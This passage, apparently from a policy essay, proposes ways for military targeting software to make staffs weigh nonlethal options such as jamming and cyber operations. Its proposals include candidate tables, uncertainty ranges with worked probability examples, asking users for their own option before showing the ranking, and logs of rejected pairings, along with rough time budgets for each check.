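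The Pentagon recently imposed a similar duty for counter-drone systems. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that anyone who rejects a request to use one must give a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also assigns each approval hurdle a responsible owner and a deadline. It covers permission to use equipment, not the choice of means against a target, but it shows that the Pentagon will ask for written reasons even when its main aim is speed.

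Secrecy is a serious obstacle, since an entry such as "cyber option available" would reveal a capability to everyone who could see the table. One answer is to have every target's entry tell the user to ask the cyber liaison officer, whether or not an option exists. The entry then reveals nothing, but the officer will get many more calls.

Busy staffs might also fill in the table without thinking, writing "not suitable" in every nonlethal row or marking all the rows unknown to open the ranking. To discourage this, the software could offer only specific reasons, such as "no aircraft in range", and report the number of unknowns to the commander. Neither measure can make people think, but a commander who sees 200 unknowns in the cyber row will know whom to ask about them.

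A fixed list might also narrow people's thinking. Nobody would have created a row for the Air Force's example of buying up the satellite images that an enemy wanted. The "other" row only partly solves this problem, because most users would probably leave it empty.

### Ranges for nonlethal effects

A jammer included in the ranking still needs an estimate of its effect, and a single invented number could mislead the commander as much as a blank. A better entry would give a range, the source of the estimate (such as trials, a model or one officer's judgement), how long the effect should last, and the conditions it depends on.

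The ranking could then show how much the order of the options depends on the uncertain number. In the earlier example, the strike scored 0.6 after its penalty for expected harm, and jamming scored 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Suppose the electronic warfare officer can say only that the jammer's chance of success is between 0.5 and 0.9. Jamming's score is then between 0.45 and 0.85, so it could rank above or below the strike.

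The two options are equal when

p − 0.05 = 0.6, so p = 0.65

Here p is the jammer's chance of success. The software could show that jamming ranks first if p is above 0.65, instead of printing a false ranking. The staff could then ask the jamming unit whether two chances in three is realistic. The officer may not be able to give an exact probability, but may well be able to answer that question.

Better data would narrow the range, but slowly. If jamming worked in 7 of 10 comparable trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.93. If it worked in 70 of 100, the interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.79, so even a hundred trials would not show whether the true figure is above or below 0.65. Trials against a friendly relay on a test range also may not be comparable with an attack on an enemy who changes frequency.

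Staffs would have a starting point for estimating some indirect effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's appendix describes automated models of how one target system affects another, such as how disrupting the electricity grid affects fuel production. A similar model might estimate how long a town's water pumps would run after a power cut. Such estimates would begin to fill the gap in how staffs describe the harm that nonlethal means can cause.

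Software that showed uncertainty for every option, lethal ones included, would be fairer than software that showed it only for unfamiliar ones. Showing a wide range for a nonlethal option could make it look unreliable next to a bomb with a single figure of 90 percent, and commanders already lack confidence in nonlethal options. But the bomb's figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that the target is what the file says it is. If there is a 10 percent chance that the file is out of date, the chance that the strike destroys the right thing falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The same reduction applies to jamming, but a mistaken jamming mission usually does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

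Estimates take much more staff time than the candidate table. A specialist might need most of an hour to find the relay's frequencies, work out where the aircraft would have to fly and choose a range. Staffs could save time by preparing one estimate for each type of target and adjusting it for each case.

### Writing an option before seeing the ranking

The software could hide its ranking until users have entered an option of their own, including the effect they want, so that they don't just edit its draft. The user's option would then stay on the screen beside the software's, and both would go through the same feasibility checks.

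It is important for the software to prompt users for the effect they want as well as the means. Users who have to name a means will often type the most familiar aircraft, but an entry such as "the relay silent from 0400 to 1000" describes a result that jamming could also produce. The tools in the Air Force's MASH experiment already start from a list of effects, so designers could insert the user's entry there.

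The Air Force experiments also provide the best argument against the design. The best tool in DASH 3 did much better than the human crews, so making people write first might only add a worse option and waste time. The human option would still be worth having if it were of a different kind, because the software can correct a poor route or an unsuitable sensor more easily than it can supply an effect that nobody requested. But an operator with eight hours' training may have nothing useful to write, so the task would be better suited to a small group that included someone from the cyber or electronic warfare staff than to a single user.

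The Air Force could test the design in another round of the same experiments. Half the crews would see the ranking immediately, and the other half would write an option first. In some problems, the organisers would include data that made a nonlethal option the best one, without telling the crews. They would measure how often each group found that option, how many clearly different options each group considered, and how long each group took. If the crews who wrote first found the nonlethal option no more often, the delay would not be worth it. The same set-up could test the candidate table and the ranges.

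### A record of rejected pairings

Software can record the options that staffs reject. When a user dismisses an option or a filter removes it, the system would store the pairing, the reason, the time, and the data and ranking settings in use. If the software recorded the rest automatically, the user would only have to choose a reason.

The closest existing rule covers software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires Pentagon software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test their code. The records are meant to let others assess the risks and trace AI-generated parts to their source. The instruction does not apply to targeting decisions, but a commander would need similar information to find out why software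 ranked a jammer last.

Such a record would let investigators see whether staffs had considered another means, which the public accounts of the Minab strike do not show. Over months, a headquarters could count why its nonlethal options failed. It could then request approval earlier if most had failed because approval came too late, or seek better data if most had no estimated probability. The software could also monitor the recorded reasons and alert the staff when one stopped being true, for example when a jamming aircraft came within range.

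Storage is an easy part of the problem because staffs already save their chosen weaponeering solutions in the national target database, which links them to the target folders. But this database is copied across hundreds of sites and several security levels, so it would be a bad place for a list of rejected cyber operations. An enemy who obtained the list would learn what US forces could do and, from the reasons for rejection, what they could not. A separate record on the most restricted network would be safer, although fewer planners could learn from it.

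Officers might object that the record would be used against them after a strike went wrong, and they might write vague or defensive reasons as a result. A short list of standard reasons would reduce that risk but not remove it. Without a record, though, an officer who made a reasonable choice would have no written evidence of the reasons for it.

If a force considered 1,000 targets a day with ten possible means for each, the software would save 10,000 entries, more than anyone could read. But a reviewer could check a random sample of 100 in a little over three hours, at two minutes each. That would be enough to detect a common problem, such as staffs rejecting every cyber operation and giving the same reason each time, though it could easily miss a single bad decision.

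### Which checks fit the time available?

The following timings are invented, but they show roughly where each design could fit.

| Check | Deliberate targeting, per target | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate table | 10 minutes | 15 seconds to read a table prepared earlier |
| Effects estimate with a range | 45 minutes | Only an estimate prepared earlier |
| Own option before the ranking | 5 minutes | Only when staffs write the attack guidance matrix |
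| Record of rejected pairings | 1 minute | Automatic, with reasons added afterwards |

Together, the four checks take 61 minutes per target in deliberate targeting. For 100 new targets a day, that is about 102 hours of work, or five hours each for a staff of 20, too much for people with other jobs. If the 100 targets belonged to 15 types and the staff prepared one estimate for each type, the total would fall to about 38 hours, or just under two hours each.

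The air tasking cycle leaves time for this work. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at least five daily orders are usually at different stages. While aircraft fly today's missions, planners are working on targets for the day after tomorrow and can ask the cyber and jamming units about them. Closer to the flight, they would need to recheck only the facts that change quickly, such as the position of the jamming aircraft.

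A long-planned opening attack leaves even more time. Doing all four checks on 1,000 targets, without grouping them by type, would take about 1,017 hours, or six to seven working days for 20 people. US forces had prepared for months before the attack on Iran, so a staff in that position could not easily argue that it lacked the time. Keeping the entries current would be harder, because a table completed in October could be wrong by February.

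Dynamic targeting may leave almost no time to spare. Suppose a command post will probably move in ten minutes. The staff takes three minutes to confirm what it is, four to validate it and estimate collateral damage, and two to choose a means and send the order. The remaining minute is enough to read a prepared table and check whether the jamming aircraft is in range, which might take 30 seconds, but not to call a specialist for a new estimate. If the post will move in five minutes, even the shortened process is too slow and the staff has to save time elsewhere, so only the automatic record adds no delay.

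The commander should decide beforehand which targets can skip the checks, because an hour spent looking for alternatives to striking a missile launcher could get people killed. That exemption should depend on how soon the target is likely to disappear or do harm, not on how important it is. Otherwise, staffs would skip the checks for an enemy headquarters that will stay in place for a week.
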